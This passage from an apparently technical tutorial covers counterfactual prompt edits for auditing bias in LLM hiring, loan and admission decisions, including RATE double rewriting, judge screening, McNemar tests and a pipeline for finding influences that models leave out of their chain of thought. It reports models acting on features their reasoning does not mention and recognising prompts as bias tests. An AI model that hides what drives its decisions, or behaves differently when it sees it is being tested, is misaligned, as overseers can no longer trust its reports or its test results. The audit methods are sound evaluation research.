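Vohra and Ravikiran's audit shows how such a control can prevent a wrong conclusion. The models always ranked four identical applications equally when the names were associated with different races. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties revealed nothing specific about race. Without this control, the ties could have been taken as a sign that the models were hiding a racial preference, because the models also identified the race prompts as bias tests.

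The main weakness of a neutral edit is that it works as a control only if it is as unusual as the real edit. If the real edit makes a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia Hindu, a paraphrase can't show how the model reacts to an unusual combination. A better control might make him a member of a Norwegian folk-dancing club, which is also surprising but irrelevant to a loan. If the real edit masks a word, the control could mask an unimportant word nearby. However, the tester has to judge what is unimportant, and a hobby or neighbourhood can signal class or race.

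### Making the input less strange

If a deletion leaves a visible gap, a language model can fill it with text that fits, which is called *infilling*. For example, "Treasurer, Eastside ___ Youth Club" can become "Treasurer, Eastside Community Youth Club". But the filler adds information. If the CV mentions a mosque elsewhere, the most likely filler may be "Muslim", which restores the feature the tester wanted to remove.

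Trying many fillers and averaging the results makes the outcome depend less on any one of them:

p(decision | text with a gap) = Σ p(decision | filled text) × q(filled text | the rest)

Here q is the probability that the infilling model gives to each version. Hase and colleagues compared averaging over fillers with four other ways of removing words. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how often two small models still gave the right label. Replacing words with a mask symbol or blocking the model's attention to them worked best. Averaging over fillers was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

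Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is, though, because fluent filler can add false evidence that a mask wouldn't, such as "great" where a review said "dull". When most of a sentence is missing, the infilling model has little context to use. The result is a good reason not to fill large gaps with a small model, but it doesn't show how well a current model would fill a gap of one phrase.

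Hase and colleagues' preferred remedy is to train the target model on masked inputs. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens masked at random. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked text, but on average 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary text. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the masking methods they retrained with, but they did not retrain with averaging over fillers.

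Feng and colleagues also trained on shortened inputs, but with the opposite goal, rewarding the model for being uncertain when too little of the text remained. Afterwards, the shortest versions of questions about passages that still produced the original answer averaged 5.0 words, up from 2.3, and accuracy on normal questions didn't suffer. Both methods make inputs with missing text familiar to a model, but the trainer partly chooses how the model responds to them. The same deletion could therefore affect a model trained to guess from fragments quite differently from one trained to be uncertain about them.

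Only developers can use this remedy. Someone auditing a hiring system through an API can't retrain it, and an explanation of a retrained copy might not apply to the model employers use.

### The dispute over rare combinations

Making an edited prompt more natural can defeat the purpose of the edit. For example, a tester who changes a loan applicant's religion to Hindu might also change the name from Miguel Garcia to Rajesh Patel, which is more typical of a Hindu applicant. The prompt then looks ordinary, but the comparison includes any effect of the name. Insisting on natural inputs often reintroduces correlated features in this way.

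In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues deliberately let a change to one feature alter the features that depend on it, so that they can measure total effects. But a test of whether a bank treats otherwise identical applicants equally needs to measure the direct effect, with the other features held fixed.

On the other hand, improbable prompts may test the model on inputs it rarely receives. If hardly any applicants combine two features, we learn little about the bank's real decisions from a large effect on that combination, and the model may just be reacting to the mismatch between the features. But rare combinations do occur, and people with unusual backgrounds have as much claim to fair treatment as anyone else. A system that handles millions of applications will also receive many combinations that are each rare.

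It is possible to estimate how much the mismatch matters by crossing the two features. Suppose a model approves loans at these rates:

| Name | Says he is Catholic | Says he is Hindu |
|---|---|---|
| Miguel Garcia | 50% | 48% |
| Rajesh Patel | 50% | 54% |

An auditor who changes only Garcia's religion finds a penalty of 2 points for being Hindu. An auditor who also changes the name, to keep the application typical, finds an advantage of 4. If r is the effect of being Hindu and m is the effect of a mismatch between name and religion, then the change from Catholic to Hindu has an effect of r + m for Garcia, because it creates a mismatch, and r − m for Patel, because it removes one. Since r + m = −2 and r − m = 4, r is 1 and m is −3, so being Hindu adds 1 point and a mismatch subtracts 3.

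This calculation assumes that both mismatches are equally strange and that nothing else makes the model treat Hindu Garcias differently from Hindu Patels. If something else does, its effect is included in m, and approval rates alone can't separate it from the effect of strangeness.

There is less evidence that mismatches distort published results. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications, and they say unlikely combinations appeared occasionally. A few cases like Garcia's probably couldn't produce the whole effect, which would be easy to check by recomputing it without the unlikely combinations.

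A tester can discard prompts that contradict themselves, such as one describing a 24-year-old with 30 years of experience as an accountant, because no real applicant could match them. The tester should keep prompts about unusual but possible applicants and report their results separately.

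## Finding and correcting edits that change more than one thing

A prompt can read naturally and still be a bad counterfactual because the edit changed something besides the intended feature. Sometimes the extra change is in the text. For example, a rewriter that removes an applicant's religion might also correct her spelling, which anyone can find by comparing the two versions. In other cases, the text changes exactly as intended, but the target model infers more from it than the tester meant. If a template replaces "Emily" with "Latoya", the model may infer that the applicant is Black and also that she grew up poor, and comparing the texts won't reveal the extra inference. *Compared to What?* points out that a one-word gender swap precisely defines the change to the text but not how the model's interpretation of the prompt changes.

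### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) corrects for unrequested changes to the text. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, their rewriter, nearly always fixed typos, whatever they had asked it to change. In their method, the rewriter changes the feature, then changes it back, and the tester compares the first rewrite with the second rather than with the original text. Both rewrites have their typos fixed, so the effect of fixing them cancels out.

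To test for racial bias, Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline renamed an applicant called Geoffrey Sullivan, making him Keisha Sullivan in one version of the CV and Emily Sullivan in the other. Comparing Keisha with Geoffrey would mix the effects of race and gender, but comparing her with Emily holds gender constant.

Let R(y) be the target model's score for text y, and let Re(y, w) be that text after a rewrite that makes the feature present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). The dataset has n₁ texts with the feature and n₀ without it. The RATE estimates of the three averages defined earlier are

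ATT = (1/n₁) Σ [R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))], over texts that have the feature

ATU = (1/n₀) Σ [R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))], over texts that lack it

ATE = (n₁ × ATT + n₀ × ATU) / (n₁ + n₀)

The score of the original text doesn't appear in any of them. The original only determines which way the first rewrite goes.

In one experiment, the feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that did start with a vowel. One of them scored as follows:

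| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the reward model seems to give vowels lower scores, but comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The original and the second rewrite have the same value of the feature, so the gap between their scores shows how much the rewriting itself changed the score.

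The method can also cancel out changes of meaning. In another review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. The rewriter added a break-up, but because it appears in both rewrites, it can't explain a difference between them.

### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the contents of a text into the feature W, properties Z that rewriting never alters (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it may alter (such as spelling). They then make two assumptions:

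1. Rewriting replaces ξ with a random draw from a fixed distribution, which is the same whether the rewriter is adding the feature or removing it.
2. The score is a sum, R = g(W, Z) + h(ξ), so a change in spelling is worth the same whether or not the feature is present.

Call the altered properties ξ′ after the first rewrite and ξ″ after the second. For a text that has the feature, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

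[g(1, Z) + E h(ξ″)] − [g(0, Z) + E h(ξ′)] = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)

because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution. The right-hand side is the true effect. A perfect counterfactual would keep the original's own ξ, which would contribute the same amount to both scores and also drop out. The same argument works for texts that lack the feature.

The theorem also requires bounded scores and an independent random sample of texts from a population that includes both kinds. All three estimates are then unbiased, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give the right answer under some conditions. It doesn't show that any actual rewriter meets those conditions.

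### Tests on typos, length and real reward models

In the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of words with typos. As that share rose, the simple comparison of average scores and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

To test length, they replaced the reward model with a small sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on how long a review is. They then sampled reviews so that length was increasingly tied to sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The simple comparison gave a badly wrong estimate. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted slightly downwards, while the RATE estimate didn't drift. The second rewrite therefore made much less difference here than it did with typos.

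Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models. Simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. NCSOFT built one of the models to fix several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the newer model reduced length bias less than it first appeared, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

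Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. Writing the instructions took some trial and error, because GPT-4o often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them.

### How RATE can fail

RATE gives the wrong answer when the side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a model scores CVs out of 100 and gives 5 more points for 15 years of experience than for 3. The rewriter always corrects spelling, which adds 1 point. It also deletes an achievement worth 4 points when it shortens a career, and adds one when it lengthens a career.

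| Version | Years | Typos | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | Yes | Yes | 70 |
| Perfect counterfactual | 3 | Yes | Yes | 65 |
| First rewrite | 3 | No | No | 62 |
| Second rewrite | 15 | No | Yes | 71 |

RATE gives 71 − 62 = 9 points, almost twice the true effect, because the achievement doesn't cancel out as the spelling corrections do. A single rewrite gives 70 − 62 = 8, which is slightly closer only because its two errors partly offset each other. Using more CVs doesn't help, since starting from applicants with short careers produces the same error of 4 points.

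This error is also hard to detect. Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether the estimate changes when the feature becomes correlated with something else in the data. When they did this for helpfulness and complexity, RATE's estimates stayed nearly constant. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. In the CV example, RATE would give 9 however closely experience and achievements were correlated. A feature with a known effect of zero, such as the opening vowel, is a better test, though it only shows how the rewriter behaves with that feature.

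Side effects of this kind occur in practice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to test whether reward models and model judges prefer answers that are longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon. Their sample answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. It therefore has more information and technical language, as well as more words, than the shorter version it is compared with.

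The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and some of that preference may have been for the added facts. The added facts have less effect on the comparison between models and people, because both judged the same pairs. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

A rewriter may also polish the text a little more each time, which breaks the assumption that both rewrites draw ξ from the same distribution. If the extra polish adds 2 points to the second rewrite's score, the estimate is 2 points too high for texts with the feature and 2 points too low for texts without it. These errors cancel in the overall average only if half of the texts have the feature. A third rewrite can reveal the problem, because it has the same value of the feature as the first and their average scores should match.

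The assumption that the score is a sum can fail too. Suppose experience adds 5 points to the score of a well-written CV but only 2 to one full of mistakes. RATE compares two well-written versions, so its estimate is 5 even if most real applicants make mistakes.

These assumptions matter less when edits have fewer side effects. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model first quotes the passages that show the feature. A rewriter then focuses its edits on those passages, with instructions to preserve everything else, including errors.

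### When the model infers more than the text says

Survey researchers have the same problem with human readers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario *information equivalent* if they lead people to the same beliefs about everything except the feature being tested. If Z is the version a person reads and B is what that person believes about the background, the condition is

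B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every person.

They tested this condition with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. A random half read that it was a democracy, and the other half read that it was not. Everyone then answered questions about ten other features of the country as it was ten years earlier. In the basic version of the scenario, the two groups' answers differed significantly on all ten. People who read about a democracy were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an American ally.

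The pattern is predictable. Democracies do tend to be richer, and people assume that imaginary countries follow the same tendencies as real ones. Dafoe and colleagues therefore expect survey experiments to have much the same confounders as studies of real countries. They compared three remedies:

- Telling people that the scenario was general and not about a specific country made no difference.
- Stating some of the background, such as trade and alliances, reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on the rest.
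- Describing an accident that decided the matter worked best. In this version, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived, and the country stayed democratic, or died, and the army took over.

In all three main versions of the scenario, people were less willing to attack a democracy. A failure of information equivalence therefore doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but it leaves other explanations open.

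Language models make similar inferences, so editing one detail in a prompt can change what the model assumes about others. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varied only the price of 40 grocery products, from zero to twice the normal price. When they asked the model to fill in other details, a higher price led it to give a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a rival product and a later expiry date.

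The simulated demand was also implausible. As the price rose, it increased at first and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded, whereas willingness to buy fell steadily in a survey of about 1,000 people.

Adding more background to the prompt caused a different problem. When Gui and Toubia specified a fixed price for a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, but including it in the prompt made it decisive. In another test, as they increased the number of personal details from 14 to 30, predictions became more accurate at first and then got worse.

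Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model that the price was drawn at random. This reduced the average error of every model they tested, by between 1% and over 60%. But the new prompt also told the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behaviour, while the old one had told it to be a customer. The prompts therefore differed in two ways, and some of the improvement may come from the change of role.

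The remedy also works poorly in audits. Telling a hiring model that an applicant's religion was assigned at random would be bizarre and would reveal that the prompt was a test. An auditor can instead state the relevant background in both versions, but only if real applications would include it. Otherwise the model may give the added details too much weight, as it did with the rival's price.

Whether an inference counts as a confounder depends on the claim being tested. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant's work removed many of the differences in what people assumed about the two women, but people still made different assumptions about whether each had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. If a hiring model makes such assumptions and rejects Latoya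 because of them, it treats applicants with her name worse. But the result doesn't show that the model would still treat them worse if it believed that Latoya and Emily had the same background.

Dafoe and colleagues recommend *placebo tests*, in which researchers ask respondents about background features that the edit shouldn't affect. A tester can do the same with a language model by showing it each version in a separate conversation and asking, for example, about the applicant's age, family income or likely salary. The best questions concern things that the edit might suggest and that could influence the decision. If the answers differ, the model can make the inference when asked, but it may not have done so when making the decision. Similar answers don't rule out the inference either, because a model may decline to guess a person's background when asked directly.

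### Screening edits with a judge

A separate language model acting as a judge can catch many extra changes before the tester measures anything. In CHIVE, the pipeline that found Gemma's trouble with "max" and "min", the judge compares the original and edited prompts, describes what changed, and flags edits that change several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues don't tell the judge what effect the edit had, so its description can't reveal the result. Withholding the result also helps in an audit, because a judge that knew it might look harder for faults in edits with surprising effects.

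The judge flagged some edits in which the investigating model had deliberately tested several factors together, and others in which the model had accidentally altered something else in a long transcript. Across five datasets, about 90% to 94% of the claims passed. The share of edits that changed only one thing may differ, because the judge can be wrong and these claims came from investigations that had already passed an earlier review.

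CHIVE also checks whether effects are reproducible. An agent makes the edit again from its description, and CHIVE keeps the claim only if the effect recurs. If the original effect came from an accidental change that the description doesn't mention, a new edit probably won't repeat it. Roughly 90% of claims passed this check too.

Arcuschin and colleagues screened whole features instead of single edits. For each feature, GPT-5.2 rated up to 100 pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (not a valid counterfactual) to 5 (only the intended feature changed). A feature passed if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. The filter removed 235 of 556 features, including 65% of those for hiring but only 20% of those for loans. CVs are harder to edit cleanly, as these examples show:

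| Feature | How the two versions differed | What else changed | Pairs rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to relocate | One sentence added or removed | Nothing of substance | 100% |
| Prestige of school | Ivy League university or community college | Often the level of the degree | 55% |
| Length of CV | Three more points per job, or one sentence per job | Achievements and duties | 10% |
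| Age | Jobs from 20 years ago added, or the career cut to three years | Experience and seniority | 0% |

The rewriter also changed CV length unevenly. In two tests of length, the longer versions were on average only 4.9% longer than the originals, while the shorter ones were 34.9% shorter. Despite the small increase, the longer versions added new content, such as a cloud migration that cut downtime by 30%. Rewriting twice wouldn't fix this, because the rewriter adds achievements when it lengthens a CV and deletes them when it shortens one. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that their rewriter couldn't change a CV's length without changing its substance. This is also a reason to be cautious about estimates of length bias in reward models.

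To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 75 pairs, spread evenly over the judge's five ratings. The researcher's and the judge's ratings were within one point of each other 80% of the time. Ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time, and a one-point difference can decide whether a pair is acceptable, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. It therefore probably removed some good edits, which is less harmful than keeping bad ones but could make the pipeline miss real biases.

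The 75% rule is more worrying because a feature can pass even if up to a quarter of its pairs have a serious confounder. If the confounder raises the acceptance rate by 12 percentage points in that quarter, it adds 3 points to the average effect, and most of the biases Arcuschin and colleagues report are between 2 and 5 points. A tester can guard against this by rating every pair and recalculating the effect using only pairs rated 5.

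### Tests on the other features

A judge can also check a list of features one by one. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to produce long chains of edited texts, then uses the chains to work out how a model's concepts influence each other and its decision. Before and after each edit, the target model records which concepts are present in the text and which answers they support. The edit passes if the intended concept moved in the right direction and at most one or two others changed. If it fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five more times.

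Because the target model does the labelling, this test can catch some unwanted inferences as well as changes to the text. If removing one symptom makes the model read another differently, the second symptom counts as changed even if its wording is the same. But the target model also writes the edits and judges them, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest human audits or comparing several models.

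Repeated attempts also increase the chance that a bad edit passes the check. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 20% of bad edits, and the rewriter keeps producing bad ones. If the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of six attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A tester who allows retries should record how many attempts each edit needed and inspect the edits that needed several.

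The limit of one or two changed concepts applies to each step, so small changes can build up along a chain. This is acceptable for exploring many combinations of concepts, but the last text in a chain isn't a counterfactual version of the first.

### What a judge can miss

One of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' own examples has a side effect that a check against a list of features could easily miss. The original patient has a strong headache that gets worse in the light, and the edited patient has had a strong headache "since this morning". The edit removes the sensitivity to light but also adds when the headache began, which could affect a diagnosis too. The check will catch this addition only if the time of onset is on the list.

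Simple measurements also miss some unintended changes. *VoirDire* (2026) accepts edited texts only if they meet limits on length and on how many words they share with the original. These limits reject complete rewrites, but they can miss a one-word edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing "bachelor's" with "associate", which turns a four-year degree into a two-year one.

A judge that compares whole texts can detect changes that nobody listed, but its rating of whether they matter to the target model is a guess. On Arcuschin and colleagues' scale, small wording changes that are unlikely to affect the decision score a 4. Each change may have little effect on its own pair, but if the rewriter makes the same small improvement every time, it can still shift the average over thousands of pairs. Comparison with a neutral edit can detect such a shift. In a test with medical questions, for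 example, *Compared to What?* found that changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of answers, while a paraphrase altered 14.1%.

The judge's instructions can also cause it to miss unintended changes. Arcuschin and colleagues told their judge to accept any change that the feature directly entails. This is sensible, because otherwise the judge might reject a change of name in a test of names. But even when an edit gets a high rating, the target model may have responded to the social class a name suggests.

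### A checklist for one edit

1. Write down the feature, its two values and the claim that the result should support. Decide which related features, and which inferences about the person, must stay the same for that claim to hold.
2. List every difference between the two texts with a comparison program, and give a reason for each. Look especially at numbers, dates, qualifications and negations.
3. Have a model from a different developer describe the changes without knowing the result. Then read a sample of the pairs it accepted and the pairs it rejected.
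4. If a language model made the edit, have it reverse the edit and compare the two rewrites. Report the gap between the original and the second rewrite as well.
5. Count words, achievements and other likely side effects in both rewrites. If one direction consistently adds something that the other removes, change the instruction, because rewriting twice won't correct the error.
6. Ask the target model, in separate conversations, what it infers from each version about features that should be the same.
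7. Have another rewriter make the edit from the written description alone. If the effect disappears, find out what differs between the two edits before attributing the effect to the feature.

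## Testing many features automatically, with error rates and costs

A program can propose hundreds of features, edit the prompts and measure the effects, so nobody has to choose in advance what to test. But the more features it tests, the more apparent effects it will find by chance, because a model's responses vary from run to run. The results are useful only if the tester knows how large an effect chance alone can produce.

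### How much noise to expect

Suppose a tester draws n responses to each version of a prompt, and the behaviour has a rate of p₁ on the original and p₂ on the edited version. The 95% margin on the measured difference is about

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For rates near 50%, this gives the earlier margins of 25 points for batches of 30 and 44 points for batches of ten. Thirty responses are enough to detect an effect of 50 points but far too few to detect one of 3 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many responses. A margin of 3 points takes about 2,100 responses per version.

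The formula is unreliable for small batches, especially when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If none of 30 responses shows the behaviour, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although a true rate of 10% would produce such a batch about 4% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of different sizes and found that even with 100 data points, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian alternative. For the single error in 30 responses after the randomNum edit, the formula gives a range of −3% to 10%, while the Wilson interval is about 1% to 17%.

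A tester who cares about one prompt can only draw more responses to it. A tester who wants the average effect over all prompts of some kind can also use more prompts. With N prompts and K responses to each version of each prompt,

variance of the average effect = D/N + 2R/(N × K)

where D is how much the true effect varies between prompts and R is the average variance of a single response. More responses per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. For a fixed number of responses, the most precise estimate therefore comes from one response per version on as many prompts as possible. Extra responses help when the tester has run out of prompts.

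Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models that answered the same questions and found that resampling answers usually produced more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for an ordinary comparison to detect it. Comparing their answers problem by problem reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

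Pairing helps because both sides of the comparison share much of the variation, as when a strong CV is strong with either name on it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in the median case across 40 pairs of models, a paired test needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

### Counting the decisions that flip

McNemar's test applies this pairing to yes/no decisions. Suppose a model reads 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions, one where the applicant has a minority religion and one where the applicant has a majority religion, and responds once to each version. It approves only the minority version in 224 pairs and only the majority version in 131, and decides both versions the same way in the other 2,145. The average effect on the approval rate is (224 − 131)/2,500, or 3.7 percentage points in favor of the minority version.

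As in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, only the 355 flipped pairs count. The test compares the split among them with the even one expected if religion made no difference:

χ² = (224 − 131)² / (224 + 131) ≈ 24

This is far above the usual cut-off of 3.84, and chance alone would produce a value that high about once in a million times. These counts are invented, but they closely match the religion effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.

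The test allows for random variation in the responses. Some of the 355 flips would have happened even if the model had read the same version twice, but those flips are equally likely to go either way, so they don't create an effect where there is none. Using many applications also reduces the noise, because most are clear cases that the model decides the same way nearly every time. If 14% of pairs flip, as here, about 1,200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. With a single borderline application, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size would require about 4,400 responses per version.

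The version of the test matters when there are few flips. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example in which eight of 21 children changed status after a transplant, seven in one direction and one in the other. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034. Subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring, as many textbooks recommend and as Gao and colleagues did in their hiring audit, gives 0.077. An exact calculation gives 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the subtraction and the exact calculation because both are too strict and miss real effects. They prefer the plain formula or the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.039. The choice makes almost no difference for the 1,396 flips in Gao and colleagues' audit.

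Like any test of an average, McNemar's test misses opposite effects that cancel. *Compared to What?* instead measures how far the model's answer probabilities move in any direction. This detects changes that flip no decision, such as a fall from 95% to 85%, but it also picks up reactions to wording. The paper therefore compares each edit with a neutral paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. It applies this method to a medical dataset whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests found a larger change than the paraphrase produced. If each test used a 5% threshold, chance alone would give about six. The same method found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it can detect real effects.

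### Many features and repeated looks

After the initial filters, Arcuschin and colleagues had 84 features left to test on Claude's loan decisions. At a 5% threshold, about four would appear significant even if none had any effect, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 99%. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here, 0.05/84 is about 0.0006, so χ² has to exceed about 11.8 instead of 3.84, which it easily does for the religion effect.

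A stricter threshold misses more real effects. The table gives the smallest effect, in percentage points, that McNemar's test would detect 80% of the time if a fifth of pairs flip. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated these figures for their own design.

| Number of pairs | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

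The correction also exaggerates the effects that pass. If the true effect is 3 points and the tester has 1,600 pairs, the measured effect must be at least 3.7 points to pass a threshold of 0.001. That happens only about 27% of the time, and the reported effect is then always too high.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look significant also causes false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to end a trial early. The O'Brien-Fleming method reduces this risk by requiring extremely strong evidence at the early checks and less at later ones. With five checks, the last threshold is near 0.04, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*.

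Arcuschin and colleagues use a related formula:

threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Here t is the share of the available inputs tested so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the cut-off for the final threshold (about 3.43 for a threshold of 0.0006). After 1,490 of the 2,500 loan applications, the threshold was about 0.000009. By then, Claude's preference for minority applicants in a test of ethnicity had a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so the program stopped and recorded it.

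Statisticians normally use this formula for the total risk of a false alarm up to a given check, but the published algorithm uses it as a separate threshold at each check. The overall risk can therefore exceed the intended level, but not by more than a factor of two. This doesn't change the ethnicity result, but it could change a borderline one.

Once the program has at least 25 flipped pairs for a feature, it also simulates the rest of the test and drops the feature if the chance of reaching significance is below 1%.

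### Searching a dataset for unmentioned features

The pipeline that Arcuschin and colleagues built around these tests looks for features that affect a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its chain of thought. It needs a set of inputs and a yes/no decision, and works as follows:

1. A program converts the inputs into embeddings, groups them into ten clusters of similar texts, and picks three from each.
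2. OpenAI's o3 reads those 30 inputs, but none of the target model's responses, and proposes features that might sway a decision. For each one it writes an instruction for adding the feature and another for removing it.
3. A cheaper model writes both versions of each input, and a judge rejects features whose edits change too much else. For hiring, 260 proposals shrank to 90 after this step and the removal of duplicates.
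4. The target model decides on the original inputs. If its reasoning cites a feature as grounds for the decision in more than 30% of responses, the program drops that feature.
5. The remaining features go through the staged tests, starting with 20 inputs per cluster and doubling at each stage. The program checks the reasoning again in the pairs that flipped, and drops a feature if the model cites it too often there.

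o3 isn't shown the target model's responses, so its proposals can't simply follow chance patterns in them. But o3 is instructed to think about what a biased person might pick up on and to pay special attention to protected attributes, which is probably part of the reason so many of the findings concern gender and race.

The filter for cited features removes some of the largest effects. Moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised one model's acceptance rate by 20 points, and adding a statement about willingness to learn raised it by 18, but the model openly discussed both. Good English had a 21.5-point effect on hiring in one test, and the model cited it in its reasoning 79% of the time. The filter makes sense for finding hidden influences, but a tester who wants a complete account of what drives the decisions would need to keep these features in the results.

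### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 CVs, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table gives the number of significant, mostly uncited features for each model.

| Target model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
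| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The total of 52 overstates the variety of the findings, because several versions of the same feature often passed separately. For example, all six of GPT-4.1's hiring results concern gender or race. Grok's reasoning mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models' reasoning, so its low count doesn't show that it is fairer.

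The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points and averaged 3.4. Excluding Grok, all 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 race or ethnicity effects favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence. The search also found features that a standard demographic audit wouldn't include. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal language, and both Gemma models and Gemini approved more when it was in flawless English.

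QwQ-32B preferred CVs that mentioned fluent Spanish. To test whether this was a preference for languages in general, Arcuschin and colleagues tried four languages on four other models, using 200 CVs each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2 points. They take this as a sign that ethnic associations play a part, but warn against relying on it. With only 200 pairs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

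All 52 effects passed a strict paired significance test, but only 35 of their 95% confidence intervals (67%) exclude zero. The results differ because the intervals ignore the pairing and treat the two versions as if they came from different applicants. In the example with 224 and 131 flips, a paired interval runs from 2.2 to 5.2 points, while an unpaired one runs from about 1 to 6.5 if about half of the applications are approved. For a smaller effect, such as GPT-4.1's 1.7-point preference for women in loans, the unpaired interval extends below zero. The paired test is the better guide to whether an effect is real, so the 17 effects whose intervals include zero aren't necessarily noise.

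Five runs of the whole search on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions gave similar but not identical results. A gender effect appeared in all five runs, effects of English and formality in four, and an effect of minority ethnicity in two. Each effect had the same direction in every run that found it.

A missing result is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect. In another check, Arcuschin and colleagues rewrote the CVs three times for each of nine hiring features and measured the effects on Gemma 3 12B using all the CVs. Willingness to relocate, which the search had not reported as significant, raised the interview rate by 2.2 to 3.1 points. One of the gender features that the search had reported raised the rate by only 0.2 to 2.0 points.

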